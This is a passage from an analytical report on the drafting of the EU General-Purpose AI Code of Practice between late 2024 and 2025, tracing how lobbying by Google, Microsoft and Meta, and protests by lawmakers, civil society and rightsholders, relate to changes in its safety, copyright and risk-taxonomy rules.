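Other additions were less open to that criticism. In the first draft, the chairs had asked how well developers should protect unreleased models against theft. They now proposed SL3, a level on the research organisation RAND's security scale that is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders but not necessarily states. Developers would review whether their Framework was still adequate every six months instead of once a year. The whistleblowing commitment now repeated the main duties in existing EU law, such as acknowledging a report within seven days.

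The chairs also tightened the rules on stopping development, although they did not mention this in their notes. They removed cost-benefit analysis as a way to restart a halted project. The developer would first have to add safeguards and show that the risk was below the unacceptable level. Changes like this one are evidence that the drafting was not a steady retreat.

### Where developers' objections changed the text

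After most of the safety commitments, the chairs added a box explaining what they had changed and why. These boxes provide the strongest grade of evidence about influence, because in several the chairs link a change directly to developers' objections. But the chairs refer to developers only as a group, so the boxes do not show which company made an argument or whether it did so in writing or in a workshop.

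The clearest case is external evaluation before release. Developers told the chairs that qualified evaluators were still scarce, that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The second draft required outside assessors for a risk only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could use its own staff.

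The chairs wrote that they had made the revision to address these concerns, and that it also matched their reading of the AI Act. It was a concession, since the developer would initially decide whether its own model was similar enough to others. But it also replaced the vague word "sufficient" with conditions the AI Office could check, and required the developer to explain its decision in the Model Report. The chairs also strengthened the rules for testing after release, to which few respondents had objected. Developers of closed models would have to give independent researchers access and protect those who followed the rules from legal action.

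Fear of prior approval also affected the timing of the Model Report. It was now due by the time the model went on the market, although the chairs encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The chairs called the new deadline a clarification, but it also changed the substance, because under the first draft the AI Office would have received the report before the decision, when it could still have objected.

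Developers also complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The chairs replied that they had eased the duty by allowing companies to remove sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The actual concession was to let companies publish a model card or system card instead, the kind of summary developers commonly release with a new model. Publication remained a commitment, so CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) understates the duty when it states that the second draft only "encouraged" publication.

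The notes do not attribute some other changes to developers. "Some respondents" objected to the rule that a report sent to the AI Office must be identical to the one used inside the company. They argued that legal departments might then insist on approving research into risks before it began. The chairs were persuaded and dropped the rule. They also made reporting near misses voluntary, which they presented as correcting an inconsistency.

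A change to incident reporting attracted less notice. The AI Act counts breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, alongside deaths, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. In the second draft, the chairs kept this definition but told signatories to focus on incidents that are "more feasible to identify", and did not include breaches of fundamental rights among the examples. They had a practical point, because a developer can hardly tell from its own records that an employer has used its model to discriminate. But the change still meant that companies would look less hard for this kind of harm.

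### Copyright

Some copyright measures became stricter in the second draft and others looser. Both drafts required developers to respect rightsholders' reservations against data mining. Developers' crawlers, the programs that collect data from websites, had to obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which parts a crawler may visit. Under both drafts, developers also had to have an internal copyright policy and publish information about how they respect such reservations.

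| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances and examine whether they are plausible; without them, assess the dataset from its description and random samples |
| Lawful access to protected works | Ensure it | Make reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it |
| Piracy websites | Take reasonable measures to exclude them, for example by using the Commission's watch list | Take such measures against widely known sites operating on a commercial scale |
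| Search results for sites that block crawlers | Make sure that blocking does not make a site harder to find | Encouraged only |
| Models that reproduce protected works | Encouraged to avoid training that leads to this | Make best efforts to prevent it |
| Complaints from rightsholders | Encouraged to accept them | Must accept them, except for small and medium-sized firms |
| Records of data sources and permissions | Give them to the AI Office on request | No longer a copyright measure; the model documentation covers part of this |

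Rightsholders gained a way to complain and a firmer promise about what models produce, while developers gained softer wording on how they obtain data. The softer wording probably mattered more to developers than the other two changes, because an absolute duty to ensure lawful access is hard to meet for billions of web pages. It is unclear who brought about these changes. The copyright section has no boxes explaining them, so the drafts give no direct evidence of the chairs' reasons.

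### The two-tier risk list and the place of discrimination

In the second draft, the chairs divided the risk taxonomy into "selected systemic risks" and "additional risks for consideration". The selected list had five entries instead of six, because automated AI research became part of a broader entry on loss of human oversight. The entry on manipulation was narrower and no longer mentioned misinformation. Developers had to assess every selected risk in full and define tiers for it, including an unacceptable one.

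The additional risks included major accidents, privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and harm to democratic processes or the environment. The draft was inconsistent about how binding these were. In the taxonomy, signatories "commit to considering" them, but in the commitment on identifying risks, signatories are only "invited to draw from" them. On either reading, a developer could consider privacy, conclude that its model posed no systemic privacy risk, and do nothing more.

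Critics disagree about when this division began. Corporate Europe Observatory dates it to the second draft. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces it to the first. Two of its three writers took part in the drafting. The text supports the earlier date, since the first draft already had six compulsory risks and a longer list of others that developers "may" add. The second draft gave the longer list a name and slightly firmer wording, so it hardly weakened the treatment of privacy or environmental risks.

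Sources also disagree about when large-scale discrimination became optional. Corporate Europe Observatory correctly reports that this happened only in the third draft, while Torchio and Goodger place it in the second. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" is one of the second draft's five selected risks, which signatories commit to treating as systemic. Torchio and Goodger may have been misled by the draft's list of additional risks, which mentions fundamental rights in general and harm caused by bias.

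The chairs narrowed the entry by excluding intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. They also gave examples, such as automated decisions that affect large numbers of people and discriminatory patterns that pass from one model into many products. These changes would have given developers a clearer idea of what to test for than they had in November.

But discrimination's place on the compulsory list was less secure than it looked. In the second draft, the chairs set out criteria for what makes a risk systemic, starting with the AI Act's own requirement that the risk be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The chairs attributed discrimination to a model's propensities, or tendencies, which they distinguished from its capabilities, and weaker models can discriminate too. Anyone who wanted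 discrimination off the compulsory list could therefore cite the first criterion and propose moving it to the draft's new second list. Google and Microsoft soon asked for that move.

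## What developers asked for and what the third draft changed, December 2024 to March 2025

Some of Google's and Microsoft's requests from that winter are public because German law requires lobbyists to file the main papers they send to the federal government and parliament. The filings show what each company wanted, who received the request and when. Corporate Europe Observatory also saw confidential papers that the companies had sent to EU governments. Readers can compare the requests with the third draft, which the chairs published on 11 March 2025.

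### Google's papers in the German lobby register

Google's entry in the Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers on the Code, 130 pages in total.

| Date | Recipient | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Economics ministry | 11 pages |
| 15 January 2025 | Economics ministry | 102 pages |
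| 17 February 2025 | Finance ministry | 7 pages |
| 17 February 2025 | Finance ministry | 2 pages |
| 17 February 2025 | Members of parliament | 1 page |
| 25 February 2025 | Digital ministry | 7 pages |

Google sent the first paper on the day of the first developer workshop. It sent the longest, at 102 pages, on the last day for comments on the second draft, so that paper may be a copy of its comments to the chairs. German ministries could not change the code's measures themselves, but Germany has a seat on the AI Board, whose members met the chairs during the drafting.

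The two-page paper, Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), sets out the requests most compactly. Google argued that the second draft went far beyond the AI Act and revived ideas that lawmakers had debated and rejected. It wanted these changes:

- Developers should only have to make "reasonable efforts" to respect copyright opt-outs and to check datasets they acquire from others.
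- Independent testing should replace mandatory risk assessment by third parties.
- The risk taxonomy should contain only risks that a developer can reduce effectively in the model itself.
- Developers should give a model's size in bands or categories instead of an exact count of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training.
- Indicators should set goals for safety and transparency without prescribing how to reach them.

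Google did not explain how independent testing differs from third-party assessment. It may have meant that a company could use its own staff, as long as they had not built the model.

Google's one-page paper for members of parliament, *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), makes much the same case in German, but less accurately. It warns of mandatory outside assessments at every step of development, but the second draft required them before release only under certain conditions.

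Both papers also warn that disclosing details of training hardware and energy use would create security risks. Under the second draft, which the European Commission had published in December, developers would have given these details to the AI Office and national authorities on request, subject to the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The chairs only encouraged developers to consider publishing such information. The English paper told the finance ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups, while the German one more accurately described the leaders as academics.

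### What Microsoft and Meta wanted

Microsoft filed its papers under a broader heading about the AI Act (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). On 10 February 2025 it sent the economics ministry a ten-page paper and a two-page paper. The two-page paper, Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), is more specific than Google's summary.

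Microsoft wanted the model documentation to leave out how a model's design departs from standard practice, each step of its training, and the computing power it needs to produce an answer. It also opposed fixed percentages of engineering hours, reports every six months, and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. Instead of such access, it suggested outside research and bug bounties (payments to people who find faults). It asked the chairs to confine the safety measures to the model, since other parts of the AI Act already regulate the products that companies build with it.

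On copyright, Microsoft asked the chairs to delete Measures 2.3 and 2.4, arguing that they would reverse the burden of proof by making developers prove their compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes almost the same words from papers by Google and Microsoft, and links them to checks on third-party datasets and lawful access to protected works. Microsoft's paper is public in the register and confirms part of Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation.

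None of the three short papers in the register mentions discrimination. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, in papers to EU governments that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The campaign groups conclude that the two competitors coordinated their positions on minute details of the Code. The companies are unlikely to have written the same sentence independently, but both could have taken it from a trade association. Either way, the shared sentence is evidence of how the companies lobbied, but not of how the chairs reacted.

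Meta was blunter in its confidential paper, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The passages that the campaign groups quote do not ask for a change to any particular measure, so they are of little use for tracing changes in the text. Meta's entry in the German lobby register includes a later paper calling for a pause in implementing the AI Act itself (Lobbyregister, 2026), so a more lenient Code would probably not have removed all of Meta's objections.

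### Public warnings before the Paris summit

Meta and Google also publicly criticised the Code about a week before the international AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly, and that Google cast doubt on its own participation.

At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted Europe to be one of the leading AI continents. Virkkunen promised to implement the AI Act in an innovation-friendly way and said the Code would not create "any extra burden".

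Virkkunen made her promise soon after the companies' warnings, and the campaign groups present it as a response to them. They may be right, but she might have said something similar even if Meta and Google had kept quiet. The Commission had been paying more attention to competitiveness since at least September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a critical report on the EU economy.

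The pressure could still have affected the third draft, which came out a month after the Paris summit. But participants had sent their written comments by mid-January, and the chairs had scheduled workshops with developers for the following week. The chairs may have settled many of the changes before the summit.

### The second and third drafts compared

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs cut the commitments from 21 to 18. They said they had focused on a simpler structure, clarifications and essential details. They also removed every key performance indicator, told participants not to expect any in the final text, and strengthened the commitments on reporting.

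The table compares developers' main requests with the two drafts. Its copyright entries draw on comparisons by two law firms, Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* and Taylor Wessing's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The entries on documentation and external evaluation rely on Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which the company sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April.

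| Request | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe less through indicators | More than 60 preliminary indicators | No indicators |
| Make discrimination an optional risk | One of five "selected systemic risks" | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Reduce checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to assess copyright compliance, including "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain "adequate information" about the crawlers used |
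| Require less public disclosure | Publish how crawlers respect opt-outs | Take "reasonable measures" to inform rightsholders |
| Accept ranges instead of exact figures | Number of data points used in training | The same number, to two significant figures |
| Leave out unusual design features and computing power for running the model | Both required | Both still required |
| Make external evaluation optional | Required under certain conditions | Still a requirement in some cases |

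Developers thus got much of what they wanted on indicators, discrimination and copyright. They got less on documentation, although Microsoft welcomed "stronger alignment" between the transparency section and the AI Act.

Hugging Face objected to the more lenient documentation rules, calling the general transparency commitments "severely diminished". Its main example was that developers no longer had to tell the companies that build on their models what the training data consisted of. Those companies need this information to judge whether their test questions were in a model's training data, which would inflate its results. Hugging Face was on the reported list for the developer workshops, so the chairs received conflicting requests from developers. Google and Microsoft wanted to protect information about their models, while some smaller developers and many customers wanted access to it.

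### Large-scale discrimination becomes optional

The chairs cut the number of compulsory risks from five to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the optional risks included discrimination, child sexual abuse material, financial instability, environmental harm and "non-human welfare".

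A developer would now have to examine discrimination only if it "can be reasonably foreseen" and is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Suppose a model tends to rate women's job applications lower. If smaller and older models do the same, the developer could argue that the bias is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities and leave it out of the risk assessment. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that developers would also decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

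Both conditions come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a link to high-impact capabilities and mentions "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The chairs had already adopted the first condition as a criterion in December, so they could have reached the new result by applying it more strictly.

But the law did not force them to. CDT points out that the Act's preamble refers to international approaches that have identified harmful bias and discrimination as risks. It also argues that the most capable models amplify existing risks because so many applications depend on them. The disagreement is largely about the words "specific to". Discrimination can qualify if those words cover risks that the most capable models make much larger, but not if they cover only risks that come from advanced capabilities alone. The definition gives the broader reading some support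 because it refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

Google and Microsoft also argued more generally that developers should deal only with risks they can assess or reduce in the model itself. A biased model may cause unlawful discrimination when an employer uses it to screen applicants, but not when someone uses it to write poems. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems already cover recruitment. These are reasonable grounds for placing some responsibility on employers and their software suppliers, but they usually cannot retrain the model, and each sees only its own product. If the same bias turns up in hundreds of products, the developer is in the best position to find and reduce it.

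In its comments on the first draft, CDT had asked the chairs to do the opposite and broaden the entry on discrimination. It wanted to remove "large-scale" because developers might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities. It considered "illegal" too narrow, partly because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models. The chairs did not follow this advice in either of the next two drafts.

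The change therefore matches what Google and Microsoft requested and goes against what at least one civil society organisation wanted. The companies asked the chairs to move one specific risk to a different list, and it was on that list in March.

### Copyright duties become weaker

Copyright apparently provoked more resistance than any other subject. A representative of a non-profit told the campaign groups that industry's opposition to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its opposition to the copyright measures. In its paper for the Swedish ministry, BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter because it concerned how companies collect data for their models.

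The third draft was weaker than the second, including on copyright. Slaughter and May explains that the second draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to assess whether third-party datasets complied with copyright law. Under the third draft, developers only had to try to find out whether the crawlers that collected the content had obeyed robots.txt. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the third draft as a retreat from obligations to "reasonable efforts", but the second draft already used that standard for third-party datasets.

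For a dataset of scanned books, the second draft would have required the developer to investigate whether the dataset respected copyright. Under the third, the developer would ask about crawlers, which may not have been used to collect the books. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the non-profit Open Future concluded that the third draft left many ways of collecting data outside the Code, including downloading pirated books.

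Google's summary had asked for "reasonable efforts" on due diligence, a phrase the second draft already used for datasets. The third draft gave developers more than Google had requested by reducing the due diligence required. This was closer to Microsoft's request to delete the measure, though the chairs did not delete it in March.

Google was less successful on opt-outs. It had asked that developers generally only have to make reasonable efforts to respect them, and had called some of them unworkable. The third draft required developers to obey robots.txt in every case, but only to make "best efforts" to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025). Google had a point about practicality, because a German court had decided that even a statement in ordinary language could count as machine-readable,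 so a crawler might have to interpret the terms of use of every website it visits. The chairs' compromise seems sensible, since it required strict compliance only where a common standard existed.

The third draft also asked developers for "reasonable efforts to mitigate" the risk that models produce infringing content, where the second draft had asked for best efforts. Lawyers usually consider best efforts the stricter standard, so the duty became weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the change because it compares the new wording with the second draft's prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model", which concerns what customers do rather than what the model produces.

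Taylor Wessing notes that the third draft also no longer required developers to publish information about their crawlers, although they still had to take reasonable steps to inform rightsholders, for example through a web feed. Authors who cannot find out how a crawler treated their opt-out will struggle to complain about it. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain and users' rights, thought the second draft had met some of rightsholders' legitimate needs without burdening developers excessively, and considered the third a step backwards. The publishers' association STM went further and warned that the weaker checks on datasets could lead developers towards infringement.

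### Requests the chairs refused or met in part

Many of the safety measures that Microsoft disliked survived. In its April paper, Microsoft complained that the third draft still contained these requirements:

- external evaluation in some cases, with a preference for evaluators who can see at least part of a model's inner workings
- specific qualifications, such as a PhD, for a developer's own evaluation team
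- evaluations of multilingual models in all major European languages
- monitoring of how customers use a model in their products
- forecasts of a model's capabilities and plans for assessing its risks, within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of the model

Some of these objections are convincing regardless of Microsoft's interests. A PhD is a poor measure of skill at testing models, and many good testers do not have one. Microsoft's complaint about the four-week deadline is harder to judge. Developers might have to report before they had finished training a model, when they still knew little about its risks. But the AI Office could respond to an early report before the model was ready for release, when the developer could change its plans much more easily.

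The third draft may even have become stricter on near misses. The second draft had made reporting them voluntary, but in April Microsoft, responding to the third, objected to "obligations to keep track of, document, and report" them. If Microsoft read the text correctly, the chairs had reversed a concession they had made three months earlier.

Microsoft also wanted to move harmful manipulation to the optional risks. It argued that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities, depends heavily on the product, and is hard to measure in the model alone, and that the AI Act already bans certain manipulative practices. These arguments resemble those for making discrimination optional, but the March draft kept manipulation on the compulsory list. Both companies had argued in February that the taxonomy should cover only risks that developers can deal with in the model itself, and the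 chairs had evidently not accepted this broader principle.

Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector also wrote to the Commission, calling the third draft "encouraging" but "still insufficient" and complaining about its reporting obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Developers had a commercial reason to claim that the Code exceeded the AI Act, but that does not make the claim wrong. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025), an academic blog on constitutional law, also argued that the third draft still went beyond the Act's obligations, and that the drafting process conflicted with EU law.

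### From a matching change to its cause

The second draft contained boxes in which the chairs sometimes linked a change to developers' objections. The third draft's opening statement gives only general reasons, and the chairs say that feedback led to "substantial changes" without saying whose. For most of the March changes, the only public evidence of developers' influence is therefore that developers asked for something and the later text matched their request. Several other explanations for these changes are possible, and they fit some changes better than others.

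The chairs' wish to simplify the Code best explains why they dropped the indicators. They had called the indicators preliminary in December, and developers could easily meet some of them without making a model safer. Microsoft had asked the chairs to focus the indicators more on outcomes, and Google wanted them to be less prescriptive. Neither company's short paper asked for all of them to be removed, which suggests that the chairs had reasons of their own, though developers' complaints probably contributed.

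Simplifying the Code is a weak explanation for moving discrimination, because moving a risk from one list to another barely shortens the text. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is a better explanation. It can explain why discrimination moved and manipulation did not, if the chairs believed that manipulation becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, while discrimination is common in weaker models too. The general principle that Google and Microsoft proposed would have put the inclusion of both risks in doubt, at least as Microsoft interpreted it.

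However, the definition was the same in December, when the chairs kept discrimination on the compulsory list. They were short of time then and may have reconsidered later, or a comment may have persuaded them, perhaps the one from Google and Microsoft. It seems likely that the companies' request contributed, because it was specific and the change followed within weeks. But the chairs could have made the same change for legal reasons without it, and they have not said publicly which reason was decisive.

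Copyright is a stronger case for industry influence in general, though not for the influence of any particular company. The pressure was greatest there, and the chairs conceded a good deal. The AI Act offers part of an explanation, since it requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law but does not specify how they must check a dataset, as Microsoft argued in February. Rightsholders also disliked the dataset measure. COMMUNIA (2025) reported in July, when the measure was gone from the final text, that one of the chairs had told a plenary session they were reconsidering the duty altogether because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. The chair was speaking about the final drafting round, so the remark does not directly explain the change in March. It does show that a measure can draw opposition from opposite sides, since developers found this one too burdensome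 and rightsholders found it too weak.

Smaller firms may also have wanted lighter duties, since they have fewer lawyers to examine a dataset. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, which helps start-ups and other small firms comply with the AI Act, welcomed the third draft in *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*. This is only weak evidence that small firms caused the changes, because the institute could have approved of them without having asked for them. Small firms also had little reason to lobby about discrimination, because the risk taxonomy applied only to the few developers whose models carried systemic risk.

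Member states' influence is harder to assess because there is little public evidence of what their representatives asked for when they met the chairs through the AI Board. Their views were also not independent of the companies' lobbying. Google and Microsoft sent papers to German ministries, and BusinessEurope wrote to the Swedish government. If a government repeated a company's argument to the chairs, the argument would have looked like the member state's own position.

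The Commission's turn towards competitiveness raises a similar difficulty. It could explain why most of the well-known changes in March made the Code less demanding, and Virkkunen's promise in Paris showed what the Commission wanted. In February, the Trump administration had threatened tariffs in response to European taxes and fines on US technology companies, which gave the Commission another reason to avoid a conflict. But the companies had encouraged this shift, so it may have been one of the ways they influenced the Code. The shift also doesn't explain why the chairs relaxed the copyright rules but kept external evaluation, or why they apparently tightened the rules on near misses.

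The Commission's five sets of workshop minutes may contain more direct evidence. The chairs met developers in the week of 20 January, after receiving the written comments and before finishing the third draft. If the minutes cover those meetings, they could show whether Google or Microsoft raised discrimination there and how the chairs replied.

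## Protests and pressure before the final text, March to July 2025

The third draft was the last version the public saw before the chairs' final text came out in July. Its release on 11 March opened the final drafting round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). During that round, outsiders had no new draft to compare with anyone's requests, only open letters, press reports and one set of published minutes, which vary in reliability.

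| Date (2025) | Event | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Negotiators of the AI Act write to Virkkunen | Published letter |
| After 25 March | Civil society groups write to Virkkunen | Published letter, undated |
| 28 March | Rightsholders reject the third draft | Published statement |
| 2 April | Reporters Without Borders leaves | Its own announcement, quoted in the press |
| April | US Mission to the EU objects to the Code | Commission confirms receiving a letter; unnamed sources describe the contents |
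| Late May | Six US companies meet an official from Virkkunen's cabinet | Published minutes |
| 30 June | Two critics allege privileged access for a few US companies | Opinion article that names no source |
| 2 July | Planned presentation of the final text to developers | Press report of the invitations |
| 3 July | European companies ask for a two-year delay | Open letter |

### The lawmakers' letter

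In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act accused the chairs of rewriting it, because developers could now choose whether to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that making these risks optional "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal that the European Parliament and the member states had reached with the Commission's help. Brando Benifei had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The other six had negotiated for their political groups, and two of them had since left Parliament.

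The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused two steps in the AI Act. The Act first determines which models carry systemic risk, based on their capabilities or reach. The developer of such a model must then assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights. The negotiators said the chairs had used the test for models to exclude risks from the second step. They added that under EU case law only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject, so a code could not narrow them. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

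Few people were better placed to say what Parliament had intended, but the eight negotiators quoted only part of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They cited the words about fundamental rights and left out the requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which the chairs had used as a criterion since December. That requirement is part of the definition of the risk itself, so the distinction between models and risks is no reason to ignore it. The negotiators also quoted the passage on bias, discrimination and disinformation in the Act's preamble, which supported their case better.

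ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) presented the letter as a complaint that the text favoured large technology companies, but the negotiators did not mention lobbying in it. Benifei made that connection later, telling Fortune (2025) that there was pressure from the United States and that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. The letter is therefore good evidence that the draft had moved away from what these lawmakers wanted, but it doesn't show who was responsible for the changes.

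Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, replied through Fortune that the chairs looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders further". A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would answer the letter in due course and would not take a position until it had the final draft. Like developers, Benifei and other negotiators could also make their case in private. They met experts from the AI Office on the day they sent the letter, and Benifei came away optimistic that the chairs might reverse the changes.

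### Civil society against optional risks

A second letter to Virkkunen came from 16 organisations and individuals, including Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, Pour Demain and The Future Society. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, they protested that fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent were treated as optional concerns.

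They pointed out that, under the draft, external evaluators would examine only the risks that a developer had identified as systemic, and companies building on the model could be refused information about any other risk. A developer that left discrimination out of its own assessment would therefore also avoid outside testing and disclosure on it, even though the measures on testing and disclosure looked unchanged.

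The signatories answered three arguments for the draft. The first came from an explanatory text by the chairs, who wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" with an approach that "many companies are already using". This is a rare public clue to the chairs' reasons, but the signatories quoted only fragments, and the chairs may have been describing the whole safety chapter. The signatories replied that only one of the company safety frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. They added that Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

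Another argument was that such harm arises in finished products, so the companies that make them should deal with it. The signatories answered that the AI Act obliges developers to assess systemic risks regardless of others' duties, and that choices made in training a model affect these risks. They gave much the same answer as the lawmakers to the argument that a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities. They also cited the International AI Safety Report, which treats biased outputs and sexual abuse material as established harms of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, had led that report.

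CDT and the other signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Several signatories had taken part in the drafting, so the suspicion was informed, but they did not say who had applied the pressure or how.

Küsters also raised a competition problem in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, which his think tank, the Centre for European Policy in Germany, sent to the Commission as part of the consultation. He argued that the draft mostly turned the existing practices of large US companies into rules, and that limits on external evaluation would help those companies further because they can more easily afford to do assessments themselves. His argument complicates the usual view that strict rules burden small firms, though the safety rules he discussed would directly bind only the few developers whose models carry systemic risk.

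### Why rightsholders preferred no Code

Associations of journalists, translators and writers had already written to Virkkunen and the AI Board on 21 March. They called the copyright and transparency rules "toxic" and the consultation "increasingly hectic and still non-transparent", according to EFJ's *Not fit for purpose*. A week later, a much larger coalition wrote that "no Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". The 39 signatories of European Visual Artists' *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) represented film, music, publishing, the press and the visual arts.

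Rightsholders had some reason to take that position. Copyright law applies to developers with or without a code, but if the Commission approved a weak code, a developer could cite it as evidence that its copyright policy was adequate. Rightsholders therefore had less to lose from the Code's failure than groups concerned about dangerous capabilities, because the Code would supply most of the detailed rules on those capabilities.

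Their objections went beyond the weaker checks on datasets:

- **Lawful access:** EU law allows text and data mining only for works to which the developer has lawful access. The coalition complained that a developer could satisfy the draft by respecting technical barriers and making "reasonable efforts" to avoid a narrow group of piracy sites.
- **Opt-outs:** The coalition considered robots.txt inadequate as the only opt-out that developers had to obey in every case, and objected to the loss of public information about compliance.
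- **Complaints:** Rightsholders could complain about breaches of the Code, but the draft did not specify what a developer had to do to resolve a complaint.

The third objection is particularly convincing, because a right to complain achieves little if nobody has to act on the complaint. The coalition's claim that the drafters had "largely ignored or dismissed" its comments is harder to accept in full, because the chairs had made the complaints procedure compulsory for larger developers in December. But the March draft had gone against rightsholders on several points that mattered more to them.

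IFPI, which represents record companies, and IMPALA, which represents independent music companies, repeated that they would prefer no Code (IFPI, *Coalition of EU Creators and Rightsholders Raises Serious Concerns*, 2025; IMPALA, 2025). Meyer asked the Commission for a response, and it said that the Code was a compromise and that it would examine the final draft before deciding whether to approve it (*Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*, 2025).

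### Reporters Without Borders leaves

On 2 April, Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, announced that it was leaving the drafting process. It objected that the draft did not protect the right to information and that the technology industry had overwhelming influence on the process (Agence Europe, *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*). Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code contained no concrete provision against the dangers that AI poses to reliable information. "We have not been heard," he said, adding in French that the organisation would not play the "useful idiots" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

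The charge about influence came from a participant, but the organisation's public explanation was about what it had failed to get. The press reports contain no new evidence of what developers had said or obtained. The organisation may also have failed to persuade the chairs for reasons unrelated to developers' influence. For example, the chairs may have thought that disinformation depends mainly on how people use and distribute content.

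Bruttin's phrase nevertheless describes a real difficulty for the others. The Commission could count everyone who stayed as a contributor, whether or not the chairs had taken their advice. In July, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) did so, crediting "input from over 1,000 stakeholders" and listing rightsholders and civil society organisations among them. But a group that left could no longer object to particular sentences or find out what the chairs were planning, and companies would stay in the process without it.

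By 2 April, organisations had relatively little to lose by leaving the drafting process. The deadline for comments had passed three days earlier, and the last scheduled working groups and the plenary on the third draft were over. By leaving, Reporters Without Borders gave up whatever informal contact remained but got press coverage for its main demand. For organisations with proposals on many different measures, further contact with the chairs was probably more useful than press coverage. The rightsholders publicly refused to support the draft but did not announce that they would leave.

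Some critics later thought the pressure had achieved something. Benifei told IAPP in July that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that developers had also obtained "important concessions". *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, also calls the result robust. Neither judgement shows whether taking part in the process worked better than protesting in public, since many organisations did both.

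### The letter from the US Mission

In April the US government's Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter urging it not to adopt the Code in its current form. Bloomberg's report on the letter ran in Bloomberg Law as *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) and, at greater length, in The Star as *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived. The letter is not public, so everything else about it comes from people who would not be named.

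According to these sources, the Mission also wrote to several European governments and called the Code excessively burdensome. One source said the Mission asked the EU to pause the AI Act's entire phased introduction unless the EU addressed its concerns. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025), published by MLex, a regulatory news service, separately reported the letter and also described a demand not to adopt the Code as it stood. Two news organisations therefore support the main point, although they may have had the same source. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* goes further and describes a demand for withdrawal, but it relies on Bloomberg, whose own account is more limited.

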